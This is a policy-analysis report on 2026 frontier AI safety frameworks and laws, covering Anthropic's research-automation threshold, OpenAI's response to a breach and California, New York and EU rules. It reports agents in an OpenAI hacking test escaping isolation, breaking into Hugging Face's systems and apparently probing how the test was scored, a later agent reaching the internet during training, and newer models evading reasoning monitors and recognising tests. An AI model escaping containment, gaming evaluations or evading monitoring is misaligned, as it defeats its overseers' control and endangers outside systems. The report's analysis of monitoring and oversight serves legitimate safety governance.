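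The determination exposed a gap in the rules on outside review. The policy requires outside review only for reports on models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only through models it has yet to build, it may have no such models to report on. Elsewhere, the policy lists outside review among the company's plans once it meets the threshold, without limiting it to reports on those models. Anthropic could resolve this by having its next report reviewed whether or not the requirement applies, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can require that.

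A full review would partly correct for the redactions. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic may withhold from them only what it needs to withhold for legal reasons, and they must judge whether the other redactions in the public version were justified. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

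Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next is due by about February 2027. If it determines that a model its own staff are using poses much greater risks from automated research than any it has already analysed, it must publish a report within 30 days. This rule could apply to the unreleased models METR studied, but only if Anthropic makes that determination about them.

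Anthropic's duty to delay when it is clearly ahead probably doesn't apply. The determination may mean that the company will soon have a model past the threshold, but OpenAI and Google were also releasing frontier models that year.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that Anthropic recognised the acceleration too late. METR thinks it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the determination. Anthropic conceded in its filing that it had missed an earlier acceleration, and that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Benchmark scores, for example, rise some months after the research behind the models speeds up.

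Anthropic's doubling test lets the company act on forecasts, so it doesn't have to wait for benchmarks. That is an advantage over OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires several months of progress at five times the old pace. But in this case the forecast gave little or no warning, because METR had already measured a pace close to double by the time Anthropic used it. Forecasting would have helped more in August, when the company privately thought it plausible that it had passed a factor of 2.

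Like Anthropic, outside researchers were slow to recognize the acceleration. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The pace is hard to judge from a handful of new models, even for people who study it full time.

Zinner objects that readers can't assess the determination without the forecasts behind it. Outsiders can check a claim about past benchmarks by testing released models, but they have no such way to check an unpublished forecast. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking. To answer Zinner's objection, that analysis would need to give the expected pace and the baseline, so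 that others could later check the forecast.

Meeting the threshold also has weak consequences, given that Anthropic once linked it to protection against theft by states. thezvi made this criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* when the policy first appeared. He called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and found it especially inadequate for automated research. He argued that if Anthropic's recommendations describe what it would take to keep the industry safe, then Anthropic must fall short of what safety requires if it does less than it recommends.

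When Anthropic rewrote the policy, its general position was that one company's restraint can't keep the overall risk low. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company wrote in its 2 November amendment that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It was considering going further by changing its policy to keep the development of such models under human control.

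The determination is the first real test of Holden Karnofsky's argument for the 2026 rewrite, that a company will be more honest about its models if honesty doesn't force it to pause. The outcome partly supports his argument. Anthropic announced the determination just before what could be the largest share sale ever, based on a forecast it could have kept private for longer. But Anthropic did not provide the evidence, and the rewrite that made it easier to admit the acceleration also removed most of what Anthropic would have had to do in response.

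Requiring human approval for each major training decision would give the threshold more force, and Anthropic wouldn't have to prevent theft by states first. It would also address a danger the company describes in the filing, that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its work as Claude does more of it. METR found that people were still in charge of the research in October 2026, so Anthropic could adopt the rule while it would change little about how its staff work.

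## OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in: safeguards before release

A model with no outside users can still do harm outside the company that built it. Developers let agents run code and use tools during training, and they test hacking ability by giving agents hacking tasks. If an agent escapes the test environment, the customer checks planned for the public release don't help, because no customer is involved. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped during such a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had tied the main safeguards for models at their capability level to release.

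### The July break-in

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got past the controls that isolated them, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. Early news reports said the agents were after the answers to the test. METR, which investigated independently, later concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

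A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

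OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on large training runs and on the models its staff used at work, because it considered those the riskiest. That was a reasonable way to start, but hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards should also have been a high priority for monitoring.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an August 2026 article on U.S. Rep. Lieu's website, reports that American lawmakers stepped up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. By then Meta had disclosed that one of its unreleased models had also hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the test. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control"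 at the company.

### When the safeguards are due

OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model by release, but for a Critical model it requires them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. The difference makes sense if the main danger from a High model comes from its users, who get access only at release. A Critical model could do severe damage during training, so safeguards at release would come too late.

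In cybersecurity, even a High model can do skilled hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* gives the example of a model that can develop a working zero-day exploit, which breaks in through a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might reach High. Its models' success rate in capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises, had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November.

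A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The July models exposed a weakness in these deadlines. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but the research model that did most of the hacking had no release date, and so no release deadline for its safeguards. The duty to protect against misalignment before large-scale internal use can apply before release, but OpenAI and its critics already disagreed about when. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) describes a February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI had skipped the protections. OpenAI replied that they were necessary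 only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it called long-range autonomy, and that this model had not shown that ability.

That defence is hard to apply to the July models because they reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, made this point to Fortune and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could still argue that a test isn't large-scale internal use, but in that case the framework had no firm deadline for protecting outsiders from a High model that stayed in the laboratory.

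### Had the July model already reached Critical?

If the July model was Critical, OpenAI's policy required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Several critics thought the model was Critical. Johnson said a plain reading of the threshold suggested so, since the model had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several zero-day exploits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed that it looked very much like a Critical model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this incident didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

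Johnson also saw how OpenAI might defend a lower rating. The Critical threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the July attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that takes over the core of an operating system. Breaking into two organisations also doesn't show that a model could break into many critical systems, and a working zero-day exploit can also be a sign of High. The case for Critical is therefore fairly weak if it rests on exploits alone.

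The case is much stronger under the other half of the definition, which covers whole attacks and doesn't mention severity or the number of targets. The agents planned and carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, with less direction than a general goal would have given them. Their reduced safeguards don't weaken the case, because the threshold is about what a model can do, and OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse.

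The remaining questions are whether the targets were well defended and whether the strategy was novel. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that an environment it had built to contain hacking agents was poorly defended, but a successful break-in can mean that the defences were worse than their owner thought. "Novel" is also hard to apply, because it could mean a technique that security experts have never seen or just a new combination of familiar ones.

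OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the rating and said it was conducting a review with outside advisers. In August it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It later called Astra its first Critical model, which implied that the July research model hadn't reached Critical either.

The critics haven't proved that the July model was Critical, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled that out in late July, given the evidence from a real attack. Two weeks later, OpenAI took precautions with Astra because, based on test results and expert opinion, it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical.

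### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August 2026 and announced it the next day. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites evaluations from the previous few days that showed large advances in cybersecurity and in coding by agents, but it gives no scores. OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

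Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

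The framework requires a halt for a Critical model, and OpenAI only slowed down. But OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical, and the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so it could reasonably continue the work that met its new requirements. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the work met them.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Its vice president Amelia Glaese told Reuters that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for several well-protected systems without a person guiding every stage, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. Her reported description is a little weaker than the Critical threshold, which refers to many systems, every level of severity and no human intervention. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence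 than Glaese described, or it may have chosen the higher rating out of caution, which would make the contrast with the July model even greater.

OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* quotes OpenAI's list of improvements. They included training Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions, and adding monitoring that could stop activity that might be unauthorised. The release began two days later, less than four weeks after OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out Critical, and the most advanced hacking abilities were limited to a few testers.

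### What OpenAI paused

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes most of these pauses up to August, and its *Path to Astra* reports the end of the longest one.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
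|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Until it had checked each workload |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | A significant part was still on hold on 18 August |
| Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
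| Announced on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| From 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October |

During the August pauses, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses, and it extended its monitoring. In the new system, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

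OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement would have covered the July test. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner. The outcome was still far better than in July, when nobody was watching, but an agent had again got through even though OpenAI had spent two months strengthening the isolation of its research systems.

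OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days while it looked for the cause, and added two independent layers of blocking. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. The longest of these pauses with known dates lasted about two weeks, which is consistent with Holden Karnofsky's view that no frontier company would pause for long because of a safety policy. The pauses also show that a leading developer can stop briefly several times in one summer and still release its next model.

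### Three stages from training to release

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What OpenAI guards against | Main safeguards | Before the model moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
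| Research: training and testing in isolation | A model that may be misaligned and could escape or cause harm | Isolation from the internet and monitoring | A review with tests of the model's alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it |
| Internal deployment: staff use the model for real work | A model that leaks data or gets around security limits, and misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring | A review with more safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards and, for the most capable models, outside testers |
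| External deployment: customers use the model | Users who want to cause harm, and misaligned behaviour on a much larger scale | Alignment training, classifiers, vetting of some users, and investigations after the event | No further stage |

OpenAI keeps models isolated during research partly because a model at this stage may not have finished its safety training, and people don't review each of its many actions. Researchers also run larger groups of agents than customers normally do, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. The company tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

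If a model reaches the internet anyway, OpenAI's systems now alert security staff and stop the work automatically. A separate system, Control Room, lets staff stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. In that time, 10,000 agents that each act every ten seconds could take 35,000 actions, so OpenAI is right to be trying to shorten the delay. The automatic stop may matter more. On 20 September a person was already looking at the problem after 18 minutes, and if most of the remaining time was spent deciding what to do, a faster manual stop would have saved little time.

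Internal deployment is in some ways riskier than public release. The model leaves isolation and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* also notes that the risk rises at this point. An agent working for OpenAI's staff could damage the systems that OpenAI uses to build and control its other models, rather than the systems of a single customer.

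Before OpenAI allows internal use of a new model, it checks whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of past work in its coding tool, Codex, to see how the new model would behave. Staff who use Codex must normally turn on an automatic reviewer, which sends risky actions back to them. OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models. Before a public release, it reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

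After the release, OpenAI relies more on investigations. A classifier has to flag or pass a request immediately, whereas an investigator can compare several accounts and notice that they belong to one attacker. An investigation makes little difference if the harm is already done, but it helps against a long project such as building a biological weapon.

OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that can review these decisions are both part of OpenAI, so outsiders have to trust them on the two stages the public can't see.

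Every stage depends on monitoring, and OpenAI's newest models are getting better at evading it. In his commentary on the GPT-6.2 system card, thezvi predicts that monitoring a model's written reasoning will soon be of little use where it matters most, if it isn't already. He accepts that a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which weakens the safety reviews because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

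On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will concentrate on training and internal use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, partly to check whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

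This falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give assessors the same access as employees. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These are useful protections, and the assessors will see far more than a reader of a system card does.

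### The unfinished rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wanted the new version to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

No new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by the start of December. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the GPT-6.2 system card of 17 November still used the High and Critical levels. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, but it wrote that policy mainly to comply with the law and said it would keep the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

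OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives a clearer idea of the rewrite's likely direction than of its content. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants this documentation to become as thorough as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, though it concedes that AI models are harder to analyse. It says it is working on a framework to codify these practices.

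If OpenAI adopts this rule, it will have to justify a training run before continuing it, whether or not the model has reached the Critical threshold. Its current research safeguards already work much like this, because OpenAI isolates and monitors frontier models during training regardless of their rating. The July model would have had those protections without anyone first having to decide what "novel" or "all severity levels" means.

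For now, though, much of this is only company practice and published guidelines, which OpenAI could relax more easily than a rule in the framework. OpenAI has already released three models rated Critical for cybersecurity, and it has not yet replaced the framework that governs them.

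## Laws and smaller developers: which agents are covered

OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework, but since January 2026 California has been able to penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is small for a company with billions in revenue, though a public lawsuit may hurt the company more than the fine.

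The companies' frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model becomes capable enough. The laws of California, New York and the European Union instead apply according to the computing power used to train the model and, in the two states, the developer's revenue. Whether these laws cover a particular agent therefore depends mostly on who trained its underlying model.

Suppose a start-up with 12 employees and $3 million in annual revenue sells an agent that runs machine learning experiments. A customer asks which of several training methods works best, and the agent writes the code, trains a few small models and reports the results. The start-up pays a large developer for each request to the frontier model inside its agent.

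### Computing power and revenue

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

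New York uses the same definitions as California. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill was too broad and not specific enough. The legislature then amended it to match California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

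The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of such models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, along with a statement by the experts who drafted it.

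| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue | Over $500 million for the main duties | The same | No minimum, but smaller firms may report in less detail |
| Severe risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same | A risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market |
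| Internal use | The developer's framework must cover it, and the state gets regular confidential summaries | The same | Under the Code, a provider may continue development or use only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million. A run at the European threshold would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

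Computing power is a practical trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Outsiders can also check that figure more easily than a judgement about research ability. But a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate measure of what models can do as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Agents that discover better training methods would shorten that time, so automated research could keep dangerous models below the threshold.

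The drafters of the EU Code worry that the threshold will cover too many models. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They want the European Commission to raise the threshold or consider measures of capability. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

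### The start-up that rents its model

The state laws don't impose a frontier developer's duties on the start-up while it rents a model, because it hasn't trained a frontier model itself. The EU Code's safety chapter doesn't apply to the start-up either, since it covers model providers and not the products other companies build on their models. Ordinary laws, such as those on hacking and contracts, still apply.

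The agent gets some protection from the model maker's framework, which covers the underlying model. The maker has tested the model, may filter requests and can close the start-up's account. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also asks providers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, the software that others may build their models into.

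But the maker sees only part of the agent, and may not know that the start-up has given it a credential for renting unlimited chips, or that nobody reads the results of one experiment before the agent starts the next. The maker's AI research threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the duties attached to it mainly concern the security of the weights and the maker's own use of the model. If the start-up's tools made the model a much better researcher than it had appeared in the maker's tests, the maker might not find out.

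### Is automated research a risk in law?

Laws in California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

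Automated AI research isn't on this list, so when Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, that didn't in itself trigger any duty under California's law. A large developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it could treat research ability as relevant only because that ability might lead to weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Meta's framework already takes roughly that approach.

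The EU Code comes closer to the companies' research thresholds. It requires every provider that follows it to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as a possible cause. It also names the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

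For each of the four risks, the provider has to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. In its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, the provider describes how it has used the model to develop or evaluate other models and how it expects to use AI in further development over the next six months.

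These reports could give the AI Office much of the information the public lacks when a company redacts its forecasts, as Anthropic did with METR's findings. But the Code doesn't specify how good at research a model must be before it requires stronger safeguards. Each provider sets that threshold itself and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The attackers a provider must name

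The Code is more specific about security. Each provider must set a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers its security is meant to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state.

Samwald and colleagues define the outside groups almost exactly as RAND defines the teams in its OC3 class, with the budget in euros instead of dollars. Their insiders range from senior managers to industrial spies who have taken jobs at the developer, and include an AI model that tries to copy itself out. The minimum is therefore close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard seems to fall short of that minimum because it excludes some insiders.

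The Code requires every provider to name certain attackers, which don't include states, and to add any others it expects. A company whose model could replace its research teams would struggle to argue that no state would want to steal the model. Still, the provider decides which other attackers to expect, whereas Google's framework recommends a particular security level for each capability. The provider then explains to the AI Office how its measures meet the goal, and may use RAND's levels in that explanation.

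A model is exempt from these security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is worse than an open model at most tasks but better at a dangerous one, because the Code doesn't explain how to compare the two models.

If the start-up stops renting and downloads an open model instead, no outside company filters its requests or can close its account, and the state laws don't replace that protection. If the start-up trains the model further, both laws count the original and the new training together, so the result can be a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model. If the original developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and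 the start-up adds 10²², the start-up owns a frontier model but has none of a frontier developer's duties. The EU has separate rules on when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it.

### If the start-up trains its own model

A start-up that trains a model from scratch with 10²⁴ operations is below all the thresholds, however good the model is at research. If it used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU's rules on systemic risk would apply once it offered the model in Europe, but the two states' rules would not.

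A developer with only $3 million in revenue that trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier developer in California, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. When it released the model, it would have to publish basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. In both California and New York, however, the civil penalties for breaking the rules on publication, incidents and misleading statements apply only to large developers.

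The start-up would have even fewer duties if it kept the model for its own research. Both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so it wouldn't even have to publish the basic facts. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, automate its research and sell nothing, and it would have almost no duties in either state until a serious incident occurred. This gap is large because the danger behind the AI research thresholds comes mainly from how a company uses its models internally.

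California's legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the bill that they might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A test based on how much a company spends on computing power would cover the laboratory in this example without burdening a start-up that rents its model.

Large developers have duties for internal use. Their frameworks must explain how they review safeguards before using a model "extensively internally" and how they handle a model that gets around oversight. By default, they send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. The public can't obtain these summaries under either state's public records law.

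The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would qualify only if their behaviour counted as that kind of deception. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours to alert the authorities if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

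The EU Code covers internal use in principle, because a provider must find the risks acceptable before it continues development or use. But the full risk assessment and the report to the AI Office are due before the model goes on the market, so they have no firm deadline if it never does.

### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document's figures for severe harm are close to California's and far below those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

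The lower figures changed little in the tests for weapons and hacking. In both areas, the top tier is nearly identical to the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had to write more for loss of control, which has three tiers:

| Tier | Ability to do the work | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
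| 2 | Has about the same impact as an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

Each tier combines two abilities that may not develop together. A model might do an expert's work while its reasoning remained easy to monitor, and the table doesn't show which tier it belongs in. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory except for the risks from self-improvement. It doesn't match particular safeguards to each tier, but makes a general commitment not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

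OpenAI lists security measures such as encryption, staff screening and restricted network access, but it doesn't name any outside attackers it means to stop. The public therefore can't tell from this document whether OpenAI aims to keep its weights from a criminal gang or from a state. OpenAI may have named attackers in its confidential reports to the AI Office.

The document applies to models that OpenAI has released. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI doesn't explain which cases, so it is unclear whether the document covered the research model that did most of the hacking in July.

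California may not be able to enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. The law penalises a developer for failing to follow its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The promise to halt is in the Preparedness Framework instead. The attorney general could still act if OpenAI made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that is harder to prove than a failure to follow the framework.

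### What a small developer can promise

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies that train their own models but are well behind the leaders. It starts with cheap tests and leaves the expensive measures until a model might need them. A company can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

- It scores below set limits on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
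- It scores below set limits on tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the limits blank and gives other models' scores for comparison. For AI research, it suggests the programming test LiveCodeBench, on which the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8 percent. If the start-up set its limit at 40 percent and its new model scored 45, the stronger measures would take effect immediately, even if the model stayed under the limit on every other test. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, published an early policy of this kind in 2024, promising a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model exceeded 50 percent on LiveCodeBench.

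If a model scores high, the company must find out whether it is dangerous, since the score alone doesn't show that. The company has to run thorough tests at least every six months and have a committee and an outside organisation review the results. If the company can't rule out that the model could automate AI research, it needs security against even the highest-priority operations by states. Before its own staff use the model, it must also publish a plan for making sure alignment work keeps up with capabilities, and make a safety case that the model won't sabotage safety research or cause similar harm.

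A 12-person company can't build that security. The template requires a company to halt development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities. So a small developer that adopts the template in effect promises to stop development if its model becomes a capable enough researcher. That is a stronger promise than Anthropic now makes, but it constrains a small company little until its model gets near the threshold.

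The template's examples are also out of date. METR suggests setting the limits below the scores of the best models of early 2024, which a start-up building on a recent open model would probably exceed from the start. The start-up could set higher limits, but scores on old tests would then be a weaker measure of danger. Harder tests of research ability, such as RE-Bench, which METR lists as an alternative, would be a better choice.

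The start-up that rents its model needs a different policy, because the template is about testing models and hardly mentions tools or permissions. The start-up could limit the agent's spending on each experiment, keep it away from customers' other data, and require a person to approve any training run above a certain size. It should also repeat its tests whenever it switches to a newer rented model, because the new model could make the agent much more capable even if the start-up's own code stays the same.

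Companies that want to follow the EU Code can use another template, which METR (2025) published in August. It includes the Code's requirement to design security against particular attackers and its exemption for models weaker than an open one. METR revised the template in November to mark the passages that come from the Code or the AI Act, so that companies can see what they may safely change.

### Proposals in Congress

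Neither state's law limits how far a company may automate AI research, and the EU Code lets each provider set its own limit. Several American politicians proposed stricter rules in autumn 2026. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported one such proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also restrict systems that could help create such AI, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Developers would then need government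 authorisation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

The pause would affect the start-up far more than any existing law does. If the start-up had downloaded an open model above the threshold, it could no longer fine-tune that model. If it rented a model that was already on sale, it could probably continue at first, but its agent might count as a system that could help create superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that the permanent ban would be hard to apply because regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far.

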